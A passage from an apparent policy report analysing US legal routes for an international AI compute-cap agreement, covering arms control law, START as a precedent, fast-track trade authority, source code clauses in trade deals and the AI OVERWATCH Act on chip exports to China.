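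Negotiators could try to avoid this by exempting military training. But China would get the same exemption, and inspectors would have to decide whether a large training run in a government data center was military. An exemption broad enough to keep the agreement outside the 1961 Act could make the cap nearly useless.

The classification matters less for private companies than for the government's own AI. Congress would have to pass a law to enforce the cap against companies anyway, and the same law could authorize the agreement. But as commander in chief, a president could order the Pentagon to stop training large models without a new statute. If those models count as armaments, the 1961 Act prevents the president from turning that order into a binding promise to China.

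Clause B, on inspections, falls within the definition of arms control only if the data centers are related to armaments. Even then, inspection alone doesn't reduce or limit anything, so section 2573(b) would not apply to clause B if the parties signed it separately. Other parts of the chapter would still apply. The Secretary of State has the main responsibility for arms control negotiations, so the Commerce Department could not simply take over the talks. The Secretary may also plan inspection systems under the Act, but can run them only "as authorized by law". Letting foreign inspectors enter a private data center would need another legal basis.

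Congress would also get more information than it does for other executive agreements. Under section 2577, the Secretary must report how well each part of an arms control agreement can be verified. The chair or ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, or of its House counterpart, can demand a similar report on a proposal during negotiations. In reports on concluded agreements, the Secretary must assume that the other side will use every method of concealment the agreement doesn't expressly forbid.

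That standard would be hard for an AI agreement to meet. Under the sample agreement, a group of sixteen or fewer H100 chips needs no declaration. The Secretary would have to assess whether China could spread training across many such groups and whether inspectors would notice. If the assessment was discouraging, an opponent in Congress could use it to stop the agreement before anyone signed it.

### START as a model for an AI agreement

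Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, "perhaps the closest" precedent for a compute cap. Finke compares eight treaties and frameworks on weapons and the environment, and assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries with a ceiling like the one in clause A. Under START, two rivals accepted numerical limits on a dangerous capability, detailed technical rules and an elaborate system for checking compliance. Two older treaties also resemble a compute cap, because they restricted technology that did not exist yet. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of future warships and their guns, and the ABM Treaty limited future missile defenses.

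The comparison with START has weaknesses. Missiles belonged to governments and inspectors could count them, whereas most AI chips belong to companies, which also use them for many other purposes. A fixed compute ceiling would also become outdated sooner than a limit on missiles because, as Finke acknowledges, it would not stop AI from improving.

The treaties Finke compares have rules for a country leaving early, but none sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. This gap matters more for AI because many supporters of a cap want to lift it once researchers know how to build powerful systems safely. Finke's proposal is shorter than either START treaty.

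| Agreement | Length | Extension | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 15 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| New START | 10 years | Up to 5 years | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years | 2 years | 4 months |

During the first five years, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also leave early because of extraordinary events, as under START.

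Finke bases the four months' notice on how quickly companies build data centers. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members with four months' notice could respond before the outsider caught up. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months, which gives the other parties more time to persuade a member to stay but binds that member for longer if an outsider is racing ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

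A five-year term would match the Interim Agreement of 1972, which Congress approved by joint resolution, so an American president would have some useful legal precedent. But if the authorizing law covered only the first five years, the two-year extension would need a new vote, possibly in a Congress with a different majority. Congress could avoid that by approving the extension in advance, and could let the president accept a higher ceiling once the agreed safety conditions were met.

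## Trade: the North American agreement, the Japan digital deal and tariff-era agreements

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs and regulate foreign commerce. The president can negotiate with other governments but cannot promise a lower tariff without authority from Congress. For most of the past fifty years, the two branches worked together through trade promotion authority, also called fast track. Congress set the president's negotiating goals and promised a quick, simple-majority vote on any qualifying agreement.

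The last version of fast track, from 2015, lapsed on July 1, 2021, and has not been replaced. The Trump administration had not asked for a new one by early 2026, according to *Lawmakers test interest in codifying Trump trade pacts*, from the farm news outlet Agri-Pulse. Some members of Congress have proposed narrow versions, for critical minerals or for a deal with the United Kingdom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). The 2015 rules are still the best guide to what Congress would demand if it revived the procedure.

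### How fast track works

Congress first writes negotiating objectives into the statute. The 2015 law had objectives on subjects including farm exports, intellectual property, labor standards and digital trade. The president must consult Congress before, during and after the talks and follow a timetable in the U.S. Code's *Implementation of trade agreements*.

| When | What the president must do |
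|---|---|
| At least 90 days before signing | Notify both houses of the plan to sign |
| At least 60 days before signing | Publish the text online |
| Within 60 days after signing | Describe the changes to existing law that the agreement would require |
| At least 30 days before submitting the bill | Send Congress the final legal text and a draft plan for carrying it out |
| When both houses are in session | Submit the text, an implementing bill, and reasons why the agreement makes progress on the objectives |
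| At least 30 days before the agreement takes effect | Confirm that the other country is ready to comply |

The implementing bill approves the agreement and changes American law to match it. Congressional leaders must introduce the bill, and committees cannot block it by not acting on it. Members cannot amend it, and senators cannot filibuster it. The Trade Act of 1974 gives Congress at most 90 session days to complete the process. Congress has approved every agreement that a president submitted this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022).

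Congress kept several ways to withdraw fast track. Both houses can pass separate resolutions within 60 days of each other, on grounds that include a president's failure to consult and an agreement's failure to make progress on the objectives. The Senate can also act alone. If the Finance Committee does not report the implementing bill favorably, it must report a resolution to remove fast track in the Senate, although that resolution needs 60 votes to reach the floor if other senators resist. The House has a similar process for bills that the Ways and Means Committee does not recommend.

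Either house can also change its own rules. The House did so in 2008, when its Democratic majority suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia. Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011. Foreign governments that negotiate under fast track are promised a vote, but either house can break that promise.

### The North American agreement

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in July 2020. President Trump signed the first version in November 2018, the month Democrats won the House. The Democrats wanted tougher labor rules, and the three governments revised the text in December 2019. The House approved the implementing bill 385 to 41 nine days later, and the Senate approved it 89 to 10 in January 2020.

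Congress changed the agreement despite the ban on amendments. Members made their demands before the president submitted the bill, when the negotiators could still reopen the text. One result was a "rapid response" mechanism. According to Agri-Pulse, it lets the United States investigate labor abuses at a particular Mexican facility and, if necessary, suspend that facility's access to the agreement. This mechanism is the part of the USMCA closest to clause B of the sample agreement, which would send inspectors into individual data centers.

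The USMCA also has a chapter on digital trade, which prohibits customs duties on software and other products delivered electronically. It limits the three governments' power to block cross-border transfers of business data and bars each from requiring companies to keep their servers within its borders. It also restricts government demands for source code, the human-readable instructions of a program.

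The North American agreement ends in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it for another 16 years. They were due to hold the first joint review in July 2026, and must hold another every year until they extend the agreement or it ends. Any of them can also leave on six months' notice. The implementing act requires the president to tell Congress what position the United States will take at the review, but doesn't require a vote. If an AI agreement capped compute, regular reviews like these would give governments a chance to raise the cap before the agreement expired.

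The branches disagree about whether a president could withdraw from the USMCA without Congress's consent. The Senate Finance Committee wrote in its report on the implementing act that withdrawal requires that consent. The Justice Department took the opposite view of NAFTA in 2018, arguing that Congress had approved an agreement with an exit clause and put no limits on the president's use of it. One scholar cited by the Congressional Research Service examined how more than 80 trade agreements ended and found fewer than five that ended without some basis in congressional action. Congress can settle the question in advance for a particular agreement, and arguably did so for the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the 1994 act approving American membership, the approval lapses only if Congress passes a joint resolution.

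### The Japan digital agreement

In October 2019, before Congress had voted on the USMCA, the Trump administration signed two agreements with Japan. The first lowered some tariffs, for which the administration relied on a part of the 2015 fast-track law that let the president cut many tariffs by up to half without returning to Congress. The second, the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, covered many of the same subjects as the USMCA's digital chapter, including data flows, source code and cryptography. Congress did not vote on either agreement. Japan's parliament ratified the deal in December, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Stage One" U.S.-Japan Trade Agreements* notes.

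The administration called the digital agreement an "executive agreement" but did not identify any authority for it. Some House members asked the Office of the US Trade Representative what the authority was, and it is unclear whether they got a formal answer. The practical argument for skipping Congress was that the agreement didn't seem to require any change in American law.

Presidents have made many agreements like this one. One study found 1,225, some of which the public could not easily obtain. The Congressional Research Service calls them "hybrid" agreements because Congress has not specifically approved them, but they don't rest wholly on the president's own powers. Defenders argue that Congress put the Trade Representative in charge of trade negotiations, which might imply a power to conclude agreements. They also argue that existing statutes often let agencies carry out what the agreement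 requires, and that Congress has known about the practice for decades without stopping it.

Each argument has a weakness. The statute on the Trade Representative refers to negotiating agreements, not concluding them. Congress passed much of the statute's current text in the same 1988 act that renewed fast track, and it would be odd for Congress to set up an elaborate approval process while quietly allowing the Trade Representative to avoid it. Critics in Congress answer the argument from existing statutes by saying that carrying out an agreement is different from entering one. An agency may be free to use a power in a certain way, but a binding promise to keep using it that way limits what a later Congress can do without breaching international law. The argument from silence is weaker still if members of Congress did not know about many of the agreements.

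Courts have rarely ruled on these questions. In 1953 a federal appeals court struck down an executive agreement on potato imports, reasoning that the power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress. But the president had also ignored a procedure Congress had set for restricting food imports, so the court might have decided differently if he had followed it.

### The Taiwan statute of 2023

The Biden administration also signed trade agreements without asking Congress, and one of them shows that a label can sometimes have legal force. In 2022 Congress created tax credits for electric cars whose battery minerals came from the United States or from a country with which it had a "free trade agreement", but did not define the term. In March 2023 the administration signed an agreement with Japan on critical minerals, which cut no tariffs and consisted mostly of promises to cooperate or confirmations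 of existing obligations. The Treasury Department then classed it as a free trade agreement, so Japanese minerals counted toward the credits. Members of both houses objected, and some introduced bills to reverse the decision. The credits ended for cars bought after September 2025.

Congress acted more firmly on Taiwan. In June 2023 the administration signed an agreement with Taiwan on customs procedures, regulation and anticorruption, again without submitting it for approval. Congress passed a law approving it anyway, but declared in the same law that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements" without congressional approval. For any further agreement under the same initiative, Congress required a new statute, publication of the text 60 days before signature, and time for committees to read American proposals before Taiwan saw them. Congress also said the Taiwan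 agreement did not count as a free trade agreement for the car credits.

President Biden signed the law but said he would disregard its rules on sharing negotiating texts and including members of Congress in the delegation wherever those rules interfered with his power to negotiate. He did not dispute the requirement that Congress approve further agreements.

The declaration affects more than Taiwan. Under a framework that courts often use, from a 1952 Supreme Court case, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. After the 2023 law, it is harder for a president to argue that Congress has silently accepted binding trade agreements made without its approval. The declaration would be relevant to an AI agreement if the president called it a trade deal, but might not be if the president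 called it scientific cooperation.

The specific restrictions are easier to avoid, because they cover only agreements under the Biden administration's 2022 trade initiative with Taiwan. In February 2026 the Trump administration signed a much larger agreement with Taiwan under its own program of "reciprocal" trade deals. The chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee welcomed it in *Chairman Smith More Fairness for American Farmers, Ranchers and Innovators* (2026), citing zero Taiwanese tariffs on 94 percent of agricultural goods and $250 billion in investment from Taiwanese technology companies.

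### The reciprocal trade agreements

In 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on most imports and offered lower rates to countries that made concessions. Most of the worldwide tariffs rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the president broad economic powers in a declared emergency. The resulting deals vary in legal form. The British deal states that it is not legally binding, and the European Union described its deal as a political agreement. The Malaysian deal, from October 2025, reads like a binding treaty. The administration has treated its deals as executive agreements and has not sought a vote on them.

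Several of these deals cover technology as well as tariffs. In the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Malaysia promises to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also ensure that its companies don't "backfill" these controls by selling what American companies may not. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2026) reports that Taiwan agreed to align more closely with American export controls, and that Argentina agreed to cooperate on enforcing controls on sensitive goods.

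Malaysia's trade ministry has played down the country's promise, maintaining that the security clauses operate through Malaysian law and apply only where the two countries share a concern (MITI, 2025). The clause on copying American import restrictions supports this, as it refers to a "shared economic or national security concern". The clause on export controls refers to Malaysia's domestic regulatory process, but the promise to align with American controls has no similar limit. *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025) warns that the agreement could reduce Malaysia's freedom to set its own industrial policy.

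These agreements were made quickly and would be easy to leave. Either country can end the Malaysian agreement on 180 days' notice, and in the meantime each may impose further tariffs for economic or national security reasons. Adrian Smith, the Nebraska Republican who chairs the House trade subcommittee, wants Congress to write the deals into law so that they outlast Trump's term. But members who support that might also have to vote for the tariffs. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the subcommittee, told Agri-Pulse that he would hate to vote for a deal with Switzerland that set a 15 percent tariff. Several Republican senators had already voted to overturn Trump's tariffs on Canada and Brazil.

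### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains the reasoning. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, concluded that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax.

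The ruling removed the threat behind the reciprocal deals, at least in its original form. The Malaysian agreement, for example, lets the United States end the deal and restore its April 2025 tariff if Malaysia endangers essential American interests by signing a trade agreement with another country. That tariff was based on IEEPA, so the president can no longer lawfully restore it under that law.

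The administration rebuilt much of its leverage under other laws. Trump first used section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days. In July the administration introduced tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners (Seow, 2026, *US unveils new tariffs on 60 partners as Trump rebuilds trade agenda*). Malaysia got the 10 percent rate, but keeping it depended on promised reforms on forced labor (Yusof, 2026, *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*). In November the Trade Representative proposed more tariffs on 14 economies after an eight-month investigation into excess industrial capacity (The News International, 2026, *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?*). The investigation was under section 301 of the 1974 act, which deals with unfair trade practices.

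The ruling makes tariffs a slower and less flexible threat in negotiating an AI agreement. Before it, a president might have declared an emergency over advanced AI and put tariffs on any country that refused to limit training. Now the president would have to meet the conditions of a statute that provides for tariffs. Under section 301, officials would have to show that another country's refusal to cap training compute was an unfair trade practice, which seems hard to do.

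The ruling didn't affect the president's other IEEPA powers, including the power to block imports or exports in an emergency, which would be useful for clause C. But three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress must clearly grant any power of great economic importance that a president claims. They saw no reason to make an exception for foreign affairs in this case. That part of the opinion isn't binding, but it suggests that courts might reject a president's attempt to enforce clause A through an old, general statute.

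### Source code clauses and AI inspection

Trade agreements also contain rules that could hinder AI inspections. Technology companies have long worried that foreign governments would demand their source code as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to local rivals. American negotiators responded by restricting such demands. The USMCA and the Japan digital agreement protect both source code and any algorithm expressed in it, and they bind every party. The clause in the Malaysian agreement binds only Malaysia. The 2026 Taiwan agreement has a similar clause that binds only Taiwan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Chinese Taipei signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

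All four have an exception for regulators and courts. In the Malaysian version, a regulator can require a company to hand over source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure.

The sample agreement might not fit that exception. Clause A's standing requirement to open code and data applies to every developer above the lower threshold, so a company could argue that it isn't a "specific" inspection. The exception also covers only a regulatory body or judicial authority "of a Party", and an international inspectorate might not count as one.

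The Malaysian text has another gap. The ban covers source code, technology and "other proprietary knowledge", which could easily include a model's training data and its weights, the numbers it learns during training. The exception for regulators covers only source code and algorithms. If Malaysia joined the sample agreement and an American company trained models there, Malaysian officials could ask for the company's code during an investigation but might have no right under the trade deal to see the models' weights.

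Governments could still make an AI agreement despite these clauses. The clauses restrict what a government may demand from another country's companies, so American officials could still inspect American developers. Trade agreements also usually have exceptions for essential security, and governments that are parties to both agreements can agree that the AI agreement takes priority. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting source code rules in WTO talks, to leave Congress more room to regulate technology companies. The main danger is that trade negotiators would copy a familiar clause into an AI agreement without noticing that it undermined the inspections.

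### The sample agreement as a trade deal

Clause C is the part of the sample agreement that best fits a trade agreement, because a rule about which countries can buy AI chips is a rule about foreign commerce. Malaysia has already promised something similar. The 2015 fast-track law required implementing bills to keep an agreement's benefits from countries that had not accepted its obligations, which is the idea behind clause C. A president might also try to make clause C binding without a vote by arguing, as defenders of hybrid agreements do, that existing law is enough to carry it out.

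But the United States promised Malaysia only that it might consider the country's cooperation, while clause C would require the United States to presume approval of chip sales to other parties, including China. Members of Congress who liked the Malaysian agreement might strongly oppose clause C.

Clause A fits poorly because its purpose is to stop companies from training certain models, whether or not they sell anything abroad. A member of the Finance or Ways and Means Committee could object that this is domestic regulation under a trade label, and that the president was using fast track to keep other members from amending it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers already make this complaint about ordinary trade agreements, which have spread far beyond trade. A compute cap would also be a major change to American policy. The Service says American negotiators have generally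 avoided such changes and have encouraged other countries to adopt American standards.

The committees could turn this objection into a procedural one. One objective in the 2015 law was to stop governments from adopting trade-related measures that impede digital trade. A cap on training compute would arguably work against that objective, and failure to make progress on the objectives is a ground for switching fast track off. Congress could avoid the problem by adding an objective on AI safety to a new law, but then it would have to debate the cap before negotiations began.

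Supporters could reasonably answer that trade agreements already contain labor and environmental rules, and that the USMCA lets the United States investigate individual factories in Mexico. Negotiators could likewise present clauses A and B as conditions that a country must meet to buy chips under clause C. A data center that broke the cap would lose its chip supply, much as a Mexican factory can lose its trade benefits. This argument works better for foreign data centers than for American ones, since an American company doesn't need an export license to buy chips at home.

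A revived fast track might also exclude China. The 2015 law denied the procedure to any agreement with a country in the lowest tier of the State Department's annual report on human trafficking, and China was in that tier every year from 2017 to 2025. The president could lift this exclusion by sending Congress a letter with evidence that the country had taken concrete steps on the report's main recommendations. Unless Congress left the rule out of the new law, a president who wanted a fast vote on an AI agreement with China would first have to defend China's record on forced labor.

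Voluntary promises from companies, which have a precedent in trade, would be a weaker alternative for clause A. In the early 1970s, foreign steel producers sent the American government letters promising to limit their exports to the United States, on the understanding that it would not impose mandatory limits. A consumer group sued, but in 1974 a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement because the promises were voluntary and nobody could enforce them. One judge dissented, arguing that these were agreements in substance and that the president could not manage trade outside the system Congress had created. A president could ask American and Chinese AI companies for similar letters promising to stay below 10^24 FLOP. That would be fast and probably lawful, but a company could break its promise as soon as a competitor pulled ahead.

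Putting AI limits in a trade agreement would also expose them to trade disputes. The November tariff proposal included China and came about a week after Trump met Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). If a compute cap were part of a trade agreement with terms like Malaysia's, the United States could impose such tariffs without breaching the agreement, and China could respond by giving 180 days' notice to end all of it, including the cap.

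## Chip exports treated as arms sales: the AI OVERWATCH Act

In 2025 the Trump administration began using export licenses for AI chips as a tool of trade policy toward China. Members of both parties in Congress objected that this made national security negotiable. Their most ambitious response was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the executive branch to notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced chips to China, much as it has had to do for large weapons sales since 1976.

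### From denial to licensing

Before 2025, the Commerce Department's policy was to refuse licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had built a weaker chip, the H20, to fall just below the limits. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the policy changed. The administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025 and dropped it a few months later. In December it said it would allow sales of Nvidia's far more powerful H200 and of a similar chip from its rival AMD.

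A Commerce Department rule put this into effect in January 2026. The rule replaced a "presumption of denial" for these chips with case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales. The cap still allows China nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. Exporters must certify that their customers have procedures to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, and the Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff.

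David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that the United States keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, and that strict controls had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the exporters' certifications, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Beijing also bargained over the chips. It told Chinese companies to pause their H200 orders, then approved some purchases while reportedly requiring the buyers to take domestic chips as well.

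Senior Democrats had objected to the bargaining itself since the summer of 2025. In July a dozen senators said that Americans' security "should not be used as a trade bargaining chip", according to The Tribune's *Top Senate Democrats slam Trump for 'dangerously weak' China trade concessions*. In August, after the president agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in exchange for a fee, six senior Democratic senators asked him to reverse the decision in a letter that Senator Mark Warner's office published as *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal* (2025).

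Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) made the complaint in more legal terms in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. They quoted the export control statute, in which Congress gave protecting national security and furthering American foreign policy as the two purposes for restricting exports. Winning better trade terms is not one of them. But a president could answer that a trade deal with China is foreign policy, and the statute gives Congress no easy way to settle the argument.

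### Two tiers of chips

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, days after the H200 announcement. He presented it as an extension of arms sales law, saying in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) that Congress should oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales".

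The first version had a single category of chips. In January 2026 the committee split it into two.

| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Main threshold (total processing performance) | 4,800 | 21,000 |
| Sales to China | Possible, after 30 days' notice to Congress | Commerce must refuse |

Total processing performance, a measure from the export rules, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The H20 scores about 2,400 and falls below the main threshold, but the bill also has a memory bandwidth test that would probably cover it.

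For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, meeting the lower threshold is enough for a refusal. Nvidia could therefore keep seeking licenses for the H200 but could not design a new chip to score 20,000 and sell it to China. The same rules apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to companies headquartered in any of these countries, even if the chips go elsewhere.

For each covered sale, the Commerce Department would have to send a copy of the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, which handle export controls. The notice period would double to 60 days in the summer, when Congress is often away. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would also require the department to certify, among other things, that the buyer will not directly or indirectly support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that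 the sale will not reduce the American lead over China in total installed computing power.

The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these chips and block new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". But it would let American cloud companies that met security standards place covered chips in most other countries without a license, as long as they kept ownership and control of them.

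### How Congress reviews arms sales

The notice period is modeled on section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act. Before approving a large weapons sale, the executive branch must notify Congress and wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can stop the sale in that time by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, but none has ultimately blocked a sale, partly because the president can veto them.

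The more effective check comes earlier, through a custom that also dates from 1976 but has no basis in the statute. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into who will use the weapons. If the chair or ranking member of a committee places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally doesn't send the formal notice until it has dealt with the objection.

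A hold needs only one senior member, who can belong to the minority party, while a resolution needs both houses and probably a veto-proof majority. A hold also lets the administration change or withdraw a sale quietly, before a public refusal offends the foreign buyer. But a hold works only if the executive branch respects it. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The committee's only remedy was the usual joint resolution.

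Mast's bill copies the formal procedure but not the custom of cooperating with the committees, and Khawam doubts that this custom would develop by itself. The State Department cooperates partly because it fears that Congress would otherwise pass stricter laws. The Commerce Department has no such tradition for chip licenses, and in this case Congress would already have passed the strict law over the administration's objections.

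Even the formal procedure got weaker in later versions of the bill. The original *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave disapproval resolutions the same special treatment in the Senate as those on arms sales, so that a senator could force a vote and opponents could not filibuster. In June 2026 Mast offered a revised text as an amendment to the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It kept the joint resolution but dropped the special treatment. The Senate bill required the notice and the 30-day wait but did not mention a resolution.

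Congress can always pass a law to stop an export, even if no earlier statute provides for one, so the special treatment is the valuable part. Without it, a committee chair could keep the resolution in committee, or 41 senators could refuse to end debate, until the 30 days had passed. Congress would then have less power over a shipment of H200s than over a shipment of missiles.

### The vote and the opposition

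The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The first sponsors were all Republicans, several of whom chaired committees or subcommittees on foreign affairs, intelligence and China. FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* page lists Democrats who joined later, including Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who also cosponsored a rival chip bill that House Democrats introduced on the same day as Mast's. The Senate version came out in April with three sponsors from each party, including the lead sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, and Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

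The main opponents were the White House and Nvidia. Sacks reposted a social media message that described the bill as an attack on the president's authority, adding "Correct." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed the bill publicly. A few days before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill, two of which contained the same typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the posts, but the company has not confirmed any connection to them.

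The constitutional objection is fairly weak. Congress has authority over foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only under statutes it has passed. Congress has also banned some exports itself, such as weapons to countries that sponsor terrorism, although the president can waive that ban.

Some leading AI developers disagreed with Nvidia and supported the restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". These companies have a commercial interest in the restrictions as well as a security argument, because their Chinese competitors need the chips.

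### The route through the defense bill

Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation as part of the annual defense bill, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. But negotiators can remove provisions from that bill at the end. In 2025 the Senate's version included Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the semiconductor industry's trade association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, and the final bill did not include it.

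In 2026 supporters tried again with three bills, the first of which was the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or similar monitoring for exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, which would mainly affect ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 and the MATCH Act 36 to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports all three bills.

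Supporters also changed how they described the AI OVERWATCH Act. Critics had called it an attack on the president in January, but in July Senator Jim Banks's office said in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that it would write President Trump's own restrictions into law. The bill's ban on the most advanced chips had also shrunk from two years to 18 months. The Chinese government still denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

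Senate Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defense bill because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran, which were unrelated to chips. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

An inquiry into the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China gave the chip measures momentum in the fall. On December 3, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee and admitted that smuggling was taking place, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, told the hearing senators were "of one mind" on national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate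 Banking Committee*). Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met anyone in either party who wanted China's military to use American AI.

Scott agreed the same day to put all three bills into the defense package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*. As of December 4, 2026, the provisions had survived the negotiations, but leaders had not released the final text and neither house had voted on it.

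The deal as Faisal describes it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. The text is not yet public, so it is unclear whether a disapproval resolution would be guaranteed a Senate vote.

The arms sales frame may not explain this success. The GAIN AI Act had an economic frame and failed, but between the two bills the administration also approved the H200, the smuggling inquiry put Nvidia on the defensive, and the company came to have less to lose. By December it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there, although it still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from weaker chips.

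### The satellite precedent

Congress went further than this with commercial satellites in the 1990s. American companies were launching them on Chinese rockets, under licenses that the Commerce Department had come to control. After allegations that satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets while investigating failed launches, Congress used the defense act for fiscal year 1999 to reclassify commercial satellites as "defense articles", the legal category for weapons, and move their licensing to the State Department.

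The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows a procedure from arms sales law without declaring that chips are arms. It amends the Export Control Reform Act, the statute for goods with both civilian and military uses, and leaves licensing with the Commerce Department. In a debate over whether a cap on training compute limits "armaments" under the 1961 Act on arms control, a senator could cite the bill as evidence that Congress thinks of AI computing as a military matter. But the bill would not make a chip an armament, let alone a model that a company trains on it.

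The satellite rules covered sales to every country, including close allies. American manufacturers complained that they were losing customers, and a European competitor began to advertise satellites without American parts. In the defense act for fiscal year 2013, Congress let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, and most commercial ones moved in 2014. But the act kept a ban on exporting them to China, North Korea or state sponsors of terrorism, or launching them there.

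Congress took 14 years to undo the reclassification for allies, and it never undid it for China. Khawam worries that chip restrictions could be just as slow to change. A ban reflects the threat as Congress sees it at one time and can long outlast the reasons for it, while a review procedure can adapt to each sale. The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban partly addresses this concern, although Congress could renew the ban in any later defense bill.

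### What the bill would mean for clause C

Under Clause C of the sample agreement, members would presume denial of chip sales to countries outside the agreement and approval of sales to each other. The chip bills show that restricting sales to outside countries can win a large bipartisan majority, at least when the outside country is China. But China is a member in the sample agreement, so the bills don't show similar support for approving sales between members.

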